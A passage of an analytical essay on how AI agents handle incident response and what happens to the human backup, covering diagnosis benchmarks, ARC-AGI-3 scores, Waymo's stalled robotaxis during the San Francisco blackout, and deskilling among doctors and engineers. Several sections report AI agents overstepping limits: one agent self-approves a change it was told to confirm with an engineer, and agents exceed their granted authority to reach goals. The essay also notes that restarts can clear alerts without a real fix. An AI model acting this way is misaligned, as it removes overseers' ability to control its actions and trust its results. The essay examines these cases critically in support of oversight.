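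He found the same weakness in the reports engineers write after an incident. Claude produces a readable draft, but it names a single cause when there were several, and it can't explain, for instance, why nobody ever tested the backup database. If unreviewed drafts circulate, he warns, the company gradually loses an accurate record of what went wrong. His team now tells Claude to leave a marked gap wherever it isn't certain, and the report stays unofficial until a person has filled the gaps.

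Datadog, which sells monitoring software, describes a related problem with its agent, Bits. The agent could retrieve valid signals from several tools but combine them incorrectly and blame the wrong component. The failures often came from interactions between the steps, although Datadog had assumed that an agent would work if each of its tools did. Hollnagel similarly argues that an investigator can't understand a hospital by examining each task separately.

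Huang and colleagues examined their agents' mistakes. In one test case, a telephone company's service slowed at about 02:15. The agent found the right period but concluded that network errors on one machine were the cause, because their count had jumped the most. That count is always erratic when the system is busy. The real cause was an overloaded processor elsewhere. Its reading had risen much less in absolute terms, but from almost zero. Huang and colleagues compare the agent to a capable engineer who has just joined the team.

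They also describe a human engineer at a large cloud company who made nearly the same mistake. When a service slowed down, he saw the number of active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database had not helped. The cause was a program elsewhere whose processor use had risen from 1.6 to 98 per cent. The engineer wrote down what he had learned, and in a similar incident six days later he checked the right place first.

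Agents can keep such notes too. Huang and colleagues built software that compares an agent's successful and failed diagnoses, extracts lessons, and tests them before adding them to the agent's instructions. Average accuracy across four models rose from 36.1 to 59.0 per cent. This is learning in Hollnagel's sense, but most of the lessons concern how one particular system usually fails, so they could mislead an agent when a new problem looks like an old one.

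### Learning unfamiliar rules without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is designed to minimise the role of prior experience. It presents a set of small turn-based games that come with no instructions and require no language or outside knowledge. The player has to find out what each action does, work out the goal, and reach it. People can solve all the games, but in March 2026 the best AI models scored below 1 per cent.

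Scores rose sharply within six months. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent on 9 July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on 24 July, and GPT-6 scored 99.95 per cent on 2 September. GPT-6.2 reached 100 per cent on 17 November. By then, Google's and Anthropic's best models were also above 97 per cent. Smaller models remained far behind, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82 per cent in October.

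The score depends on both whether a player finishes and how many actions it needs. For comparison, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. Astra's notes from the games show that it recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact notation, then used them to plan several moves ahead.

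Memory made a large difference to Astra's score. It scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, where the model can carry forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's own features for preserving its earlier reasoning. An agent could therefore be considerably more or less adaptable in use than in testing if the employer changes the set-up.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that only people can work out an unfamiliar situation, and they make some of the earlier evidence look dated. Palcuie gave his talk in the month the best models scored below 1 per cent, and both tests that broke agents' tools used Claude Haiku 4.5, an older version of a model that still does badly on the games.

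But the games leave out part of what makes a surprise difficult. A player knows from the first move that the rules are unknown and has no routine to abandon. The pilots of flight 232 had to realise that their usual controls had stopped working, and the nurses on the insulin ward had no reason to think that Thursday differed from Monday. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed goals and that the same action always has the same effect, whereas in a hospital the kitchen and the X-ray department make their own changes. A wrong guess in a game also wastes only a few moves.

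Astra's results on service failures suggest that the skill does not transfer completely. It is not among the top three models on ITBench-AA, so it scored no more than 52.5 per cent. It may sometimes have stopped investigating too early, since it averaged 12.9 steps per incident, the fewest of any model. Its score may also have suffered because the test supplies only stored records, so it could not experiment.

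### Whether a recovery serves the purpose of the work

Any move that the program accepts is a fair way to win a game, but an agent at work can restore the measurements and still defeat their purpose. Suppose the agent in charge of the insulin round had cancelled Thursday's injections because the trays were late. A score that counted collapses would show a perfect recovery, since nobody would have collapsed, but eight diabetic patients would have eaten without insulin.

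Tests of service repair have the same problem. Clark and colleagues point out that in 8 of the 18 repair problems in the original ITBench, a program that keeps restarting parts of the service can clear the alert without fixing the fault. SREGym therefore checks whether the service itself is healthy. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test in which agents look after a service over a long period, also accounts for severe safety violations. It compares the harm to users with the harm that occurs if nobody intervenes, which would reveal an agent whose repairs make matters worse.

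Sometimes the only way to recover and still achieve the purpose of the work is to break a rule. US flight rules allow for this. Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them the final say over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from any of the general flight rules, but only as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can then ask for a written report. Pilots have this discretion because nobody can list in advance which rules an emergency will require them to break. The rule limits that discretion by holding a particular person, usually aboard the aircraft, accountable for how they used it.

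An AI agent's authority normally consists of the permissions it was given at setup. These don't widen in an emergency, so an agent with narrow permissions may identify the right remedy and be unable to apply it. An agent with broad permissions keeps them even when it has misdiagnosed the problem, for example by mistaking a lost cache for a shortage of servers. An agent can't lose a licence or explain itself to a court, so the organisation that deploys it has to answer for what it does.

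Agents have sometimes reached a goal by exceeding the authority people had given them. This differs from the resourcefulness people admire in the crew of flight 232, though the two could look alike. The law had given Captain Haynes the authority to decide, and passengers and regulators knew whom to hold responsible. An agent that decides for itself that an emergency justifies breaking a rule has no such authority. Even if the result is good, the employer has learned that the limits it set do not constrain the agent.

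An employer could copy part of the pilots' arrangement by letting the on-call engineer declare an emergency, which would give the agent wider permissions for an hour and keep a record for later review. The agent would respond quickly and suggest some of the ideas, but the engineer would decide how far to depart from the rules and be accountable for that decision. This would work better for website failures than for aircraft emergencies, and it requires an engineer who still understands the service well enough to judge the agent's proposals.

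## Whether the people kept as backup can still step in

Most companies that hand work to machines keep some people for the cases the machines cannot handle. Google's agent, for instance, calls an engineer when it can't find the cause of a failure. An employer may save money on routine work this way, but it keeps its adaptive capacity only if enough people are free when trouble comes and are still good at work they now seldom do.

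### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's electricity customers (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though it is not clear how many were on the road. These cars differ from the agents that repair software, but Waymo divides the work as many employers of agents plan to, with the machine doing the job and a small group of people elsewhere handling the exceptions.

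Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Occasionally a car sends a remote helper a request to confirm its choice. The helper replies with advice, which the car's software can accept or reject, but doesn't steer the car. During the blackout so many requests arrived at once that the helpers fell behind, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

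*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one for every four or five dark signals crossed, though some of the stoppages may have happened away from those signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo had fewer cars than that in the city, so the figure presumably counts stoppages too. People had to retrieve cars in person at least 63 times. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

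The blackout also overloaded Waymo's hotline, a second human backup. The city's emergency staff called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025) points out that this safety measure created a new way for the cars to fail.

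### Three explanations of the backlog

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. Waymo suspended the service only that evening, but Koopman thought it should have done so as soon as the cars began having trouble.

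The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo published its own. The blackout may have cut the mobile connection between the cars and the helpers. The cars' software may also have rejected all the advice the helpers could offer. Or Waymo may have managed the queue badly, which could make delays much longer than a shortage of helpers would by itself.

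Photographs from that night support his point about the queue, since they show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose car A cannot move until car B does, but A's request came first. A helper who answers A wastes 30 seconds, and B is still in the way. To clear the junction, somebody has to see that B should go first, which Smith thinks is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

Waymo's account confirms the backlog. The company also told reporters that poor local connectivity had delayed some answers, according to an article on Lightsource. It has not said how much each problem contributed, which matters because extra helpers could reduce a backlog but could not help a car that has lost its connection. In January its representative also declined to give state regulators a timeline or the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi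 numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

### Why staffing for the average fails

Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city, each car asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. The requests add up to 400 minutes of work an hour, so the company needs about seven helpers working without pause. If a blackout makes each car ask twelve times an hour, the company needs 80.

A cautious company might keep 20 helpers on duty, about three times as many as an ordinary hour requires. Together they can answer 2,400 requests an hour. A car that is already waiting doesn't send another request, so the queue stops growing once few enough cars are moving for the helpers to keep up. If each moving car sends twelve requests an hour, that happens when 200 cars are driving and 600 are waiting.

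| Requests per car, per hour of driving | Helpers needed | Cars standing still with 20 helpers | Typical time until a car gets its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | about 7 | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 40 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 80 | 600 | 15 minutes |

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry in one street and roadworks in another, so their requests are spread fairly evenly over time. The 800 cars would send about 133 requests in ten minutes and hardly ever more than 170, so a few spare helpers would cover the variation. In a blackout, the cars all need help for the same reason, and the requests rise together. A manager who looked only at the yearly average would miss this risk, because ten hours of blackout a year would raise the average only from 1 request per car per hour to about 1.01.

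The request rates here are invented because the real ones are secret. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies his staff questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often helpers step in. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, some of whom also deal with collisions and emergency services. The example would need 80 helpers, more than that entire shift. But with a worldwide team, helpers for other cities can assist during a blackout in one city, provided the network still works.

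Helpers can also be wrong. Markey's staff cite a federal investigation into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a helper gave the car incorrect information. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but this time it did not. A helper with hundreds of cars waiting would presumably make more such mistakes.

### What Waymo changed, and how the cars have done since

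Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. Its director of product management said at the city's hearing in March 2026 that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and that cars then don't need to ask for help at dark signals. In the example, this would move the company from the bottom row of the table to the top without hiring anyone. Waymo also told the city that it now sorts problems by priority, but would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

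Waymo announced the software change within three days of the blackout, so its engineers did adapt, but too late to help anyone that night. The change also removes a safety check. The amount of protection lost depends on how often a helper's answer used to change what a car did, and Waymo has not published that figure.

No blackout of similar size seems to have tested the change so far, but the cars have faced other unusual conditions. On 4 July 2026, dozens of them stalled in the traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and several ran out of battery and had to be towed (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Traffic lights were not the problem, so the fix for blackouts helped little. Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to require companies to prove that their cars can cope with large crowds (KQED, 2026, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*). This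 fits Dekker and Woods's complaint that people fix each failure separately and then face a different one.

According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo recalled its cars for a software update in November 2026, partly because they had trouble at junctions where someone was directing traffic by hand. Police directed traffic at many junctions during the blackout, so a car that no longer asks for help at dark signals could still get stuck or do the wrong thing when it meets an officer there.

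### Bainbridge's argument about practice

Waymo's helpers were overloaded, but nothing suggests that they had forgotten how to judge a junction. They hold driving licences and answer questions from cars all day, whereas Bainbridge (1983) was concerned about people who hardly do the work any more.

J. Paul Reed, who manages incidents at the financial company Chime, sets out Bainbridge's argument in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, a talk for software engineers. Manual skills get worse when people don't use them. People also need to know a system well to invent a new strategy, and they learn it largely by working with it. The first people to supervise an automated plant once ran it by hand, so they can rely on their old skills for years, but their successors never had those skills. Employers then give written instructions to these successors, whose job is to handle cases the instructions don't cover.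 Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced the automation, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

Suppose six engineers share 600 incidents a year, of which 570 are routine and 30 are hard. Each engineer handles about 95 routine incidents and 5 hard ones. If an agent takes over all the routine ones, each engineer is left with one hard incident about every ten weeks. Engineers who have been there for years may manage. A new engineer will face their first hard incident without having learned from routine ones how the system behaves.

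The engineers' average repair time would rise even if they were as skilled as before, because only the hard incidents would be left. An employer could easily mistake this for a decline in skill. Checking for a real decline would mean comparing similar incidents, and with 30 a year that would take a long time.

Bainbridge's argument also assumes that routine work prepares people for hard cases. This seems likely when engineers learn from routine faults what a healthy service looks like. It is less obvious for tasks like retyping a password or restarting a server, and an engineer freed from such tasks could spend the time studying the system.

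### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

In a recent study, Krzysztof Budzyn and colleagues measured how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had begun using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool for spotting growths at the end of 2021, and then randomly chose which examinations would use it. The researchers later compared the detection rate in examinations without AI from the three months before the change with the rate in those from the three months after.

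According to Scimex, a science news service, the study covered 795 examinations before and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. Awesome Capital (2025), a blog that reposted a medical news report, gives a P value of 0.0089, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a difference this large. The size of the fall is much less certain. A simple calculation from the published numbers gives a range of about 1.5 to 10.5 percentage points.

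The study does not show that AI caused the fall. The centres randomly assigned examinations to AI only after they had introduced it, so the comparison between before and after is not randomised. The patients may have been different after the change, or the doctors busier. There is some reason to suspect this, because examinations with AI did not find adenomas significantly more often than unaided examinations had before the change. If the tool helps at all, something else may have been lowering detection in the later months. But the result would look the same if the doctors had become less attentive in general and the tool only made up for it.

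The fall was larger at centres that started with higher rates, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers took this as a sign that highly skilled doctors can be affected too. The larger fall could also be partly statistical, because a centre that had an unusually good three months would probably have done worse in the next three anyway.

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Catherine Menon calls the study the first with real-world data that "might potentially indicate" a loss of skill from using AI in colonoscopy. Her caution seems right, partly because three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 examinations to lose a skill. It seems more likely that their habits changed, for example that they searched less actively because a machine usually points out growths, and that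 might be easier to reverse.

Finding growths depends on careful looking, and the doctors always knew what they were looking for, so the study is little evidence of whether people lose the ability to work out something new. It is still a warning to employers, because these doctors still did some examinations without AI, and an engineer who hands every routine incident to an agent gets less practice than they did.

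### When relying on AI lengthens a recovery

People can also slow a recovery by turning to AI during it. Reed collected several cases from engineers at different companies. In one, a company was moving a service from the programming language Java to Go, and the Go version left some data unlabelled. The engineers asked an AI tool to translate the missing piece of Java, a task Reed would have expected it to do well. The new code caused a second incident, and the clean-up took days.

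The engineers were using AI because they didn't know Go and the person who had written the service had left. So they couldn't review the code properly, and they forgot to ask for tests. Reed thinks the AI made the incident two to three times longer, though he says he can't prove it. Because the AI could write Go, it was less obvious that nobody on the team could. Reed thinks the person in charge would have found someone who knew Go if the team had mentioned that it was relying on AI.

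In another case, an engineer told a coding agent to add some text to a program and to ask for confirmation before making the change. The agent passed the job to a second agent, looked at the result and approved it on the engineer's behalf, so the engineer, who had been ready to step in, never got the chance. This caused an incident too.

These cases show how reliance on AI can go wrong, but not how often. Engineers are more likely to share stories about failures than about an agent that saved them an hour, and Reed's job is to deal with incidents.

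Reed describes a study of nurses that gives better evidence, apparently the same one Woods mentions in his talk. Nurses performed 53 to 67 per cent better with AI predictions than without them when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. If every prediction were one of these two kinds and each effect were in the middle of its range, the AI would have to be right about 64 per cent of the time for the gains to offset the losses. Most real predictions fall somewhere in between, so this is not a usable threshold. But the figures show that a person checking the AI's work is a weak safeguard against its worst errors, which are the ones the person is there to catch.

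### Fixation, and why hard incidents need several responders

Lorin Hochstein, the engineer who writes Surfing Complexity, argues in *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* that one person is not enough of a backup, however skilled. Someone working alone can fixate, which means staying with one explanation or plan after the evidence contradicts it. Hochstein notes that coding agents already do this when they keep working on an approach that isn't working. He expects future agents to fixate less, but he doubts that any single agent will ever stop completely, because very intelligent people also do it. A company has to recover from every incident, and sooner or later a responder working alone will get stuck on one that matters.

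The best protection against a wrong diagnosis is a second responder who sees the problem differently and asks how the first one knows that the cause is X rather than Y. Hard incidents also need several people because each knows only part of the system. For example, the team that runs a database can see that it is suddenly getting a different kind of request, but has to ask another team why.

Several people or agents working on a problem need *common ground*, the shared and current understanding that lets them work together. They have to know whether customers are still affected, which explanations are still possible, and who is checking each one. This knowledge goes out of date within minutes. A reader's comment under Hochstein's post describes what can happen without common ground. An agent changes a setting, someone else doesn't recognize the change and reverses it, and the agent changes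 the setting again.

Many companies give the job of maintaining common ground to an *incident manager*. Hochstein listed nine products that diagnose or repair failures but knew of none that tried to do this. An agent can summarise an incident for a newcomer who asks, which he considers very useful. But an incident manager also has to notice when somebody is confused or working from old information, and tell them without being asked. To do that, an agent would need a good idea of what each responder believes. One company, Vibranium Labs, replied under the post that it was building such a product. This is only a vendor's stated plan, and it is an open question whether any product now does the job well.

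A badly timed attempt to help can make things worse. Reed describes an AI tool that joined an incident discussion uninvited to announce that two people were away from their desks and would be back soon, which everyone had just read in the same discussion.

Hochstein's argument about fixation is convincing, and the repair agents in SREGym did tend to stay with the first plausible anomaly they found. But it shows only that a company needs several responders with different perspectives, and some of them could be agents. Agents from different suppliers might be enough for many incidents, although their mistakes are more alike than one would hope. Hochstein goes further in a later post, *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, and says that because the best people struggle to work out how a broken system fits together, AI will struggle too. This inference is weak. GPT-6 Astra learns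 the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, so a task that is hard for people need not be equally hard for a machine.

Reed says people can coordinate during an incident because they can tell each other what they are paying attention to, ask a colleague to drop one thing and look at another, and often predict what a colleague will do. He says automation offers none of these. That is true of a script, but an engineer can ask an AI agent what it is working on and tell it to stop. The answer may be inaccurate, though, and the agent may not obey, as the engineer who had asked for confirmation discovered.

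Agents also add to people's coordination work. Hochstein expects engineers to spend more time directing several agents at once, on top of working with colleagues. Meanwhile, some companies are cutting the managers who used to do much of the coordinating. A backup engineer who is supervising ten agents may have little attention left to step in when one of them fails.

### Ways to keep people able to help

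**Practice without AI.** Reed recommends simulated outages and "game days", when engineers break something on purpose and practice responding. Koopman wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. Both ideas seem sensible, but neither Reed nor Koopman offers evidence that these exercises keep people skilled once AI does the daily work. Experience in aviation is mixed. Airlines train pilots to handle failed airspeed instruments, but these failures still confuse highly skilled pilots.

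An employer could also give people a random tenth of the routine incidents to handle without the agent. In the example of the six engineers, each would get about nine or ten a year in addition to the hard ones. Repairs would sometimes be slower, and the employer would have to exclude incidents where a delay is dangerous. But it would learn how people and the agent compare on the same kind of work, and whether the engineers were getting slower from one year to the next, which it can't learn if the agent takes everything it can handle. This practice may not be enough to maintain the engineers' skills, since the doctors' detection rate in the Polish study fell even though they kept doing some examinations unaided.

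People also learn by explaining what went wrong. Hochstein is happy for AI to gather material for an incident report but wants a person to write it, because writing shows people what they have not understood. A test may catch an error in an agent's code, but there is no such test for a report that is plausible and false. Reed adds that a summary covers only what somebody wrote down. He remembers an incident caused by someone coming back from holiday, a cause he doesn't expect an AI to discover.

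Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require robotaxi companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also want to require further permits once a company's fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The overload calculation supports them, but it also shows why companies resist. In the example, 73 of the 80 helpers would have nothing to do on most days, and they would get out of practice unless they took turns on the ordinary shifts.

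A company that keeps no backup staff may still be relying on people whom someone else pays. On the night of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency crews moved some of Waymo's cars themselves. Smith says that first responders in such cities are in effect subsidising the operation of automated vehicles, and Waymo accepted at the hearing that they should not have to. An employer that plans to rely on a supplier's engineers or another department in an emergency should check whether they have agreed to help and whether they would be busy with the same emergency.

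Woods's custom-made "What's Next" diagrams are an early attempt to make agents show what they will do next. The study of nurses offers some evidence on what to display. As Reed reads its results, the nurses did better when the AI gave only an explanation than when it also gave a recommendation. But Woods reports that explanations did not improve joint performance. The two accounts may be compatible if adding an explanation to a recommendation does little good, but leaving out the recommendation makes people look at the evidence for themselves.

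Showing a plan also helps only if the agent waits for approval. The agent that approved its own change had been told to ask first, but nothing stopped it from going ahead. A separate program that blocks the change until a person approves it, like the one Google uses, is much harder to get around. Reed's main request is simpler and takes almost no effort. He asks engineers to tell the incident manager whenever they are using AI and what for, so that the manager can look for someone with the missing expertise.

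A company can decide in advance when its machines should slow down, do less or stop. Reed suggests slowing automation during an incident to give people time to think. Smith quotes a US government advisory committee that in 2024, before the blackout, recommended "break-the-glass plans" for emergencies.

Waymo has since done something close to what Koopman advised. It tracked a storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused service at about eleven in the morning on 18 November 2026, when heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Several cars still got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026), but this looks much better than what happened in the blackout. However, the storm had been forecast, and a substation fire can't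 be. For events without warning, the company needs a measurable trigger for pausing new trips, such as cars waiting more than two minutes on average for an answer.

Stopping is also easier for some employers than for others. A taxi company that pauses its service loses a day's fares, and its passengers can usually find another way home. A hospital that pauses the agent running its insulin round still has eight patients who need their injections in time for their meal. It would need nurses who could take over within minutes, who knew which patients had already had their insulin, and who had done the round recently enough to do it safely.
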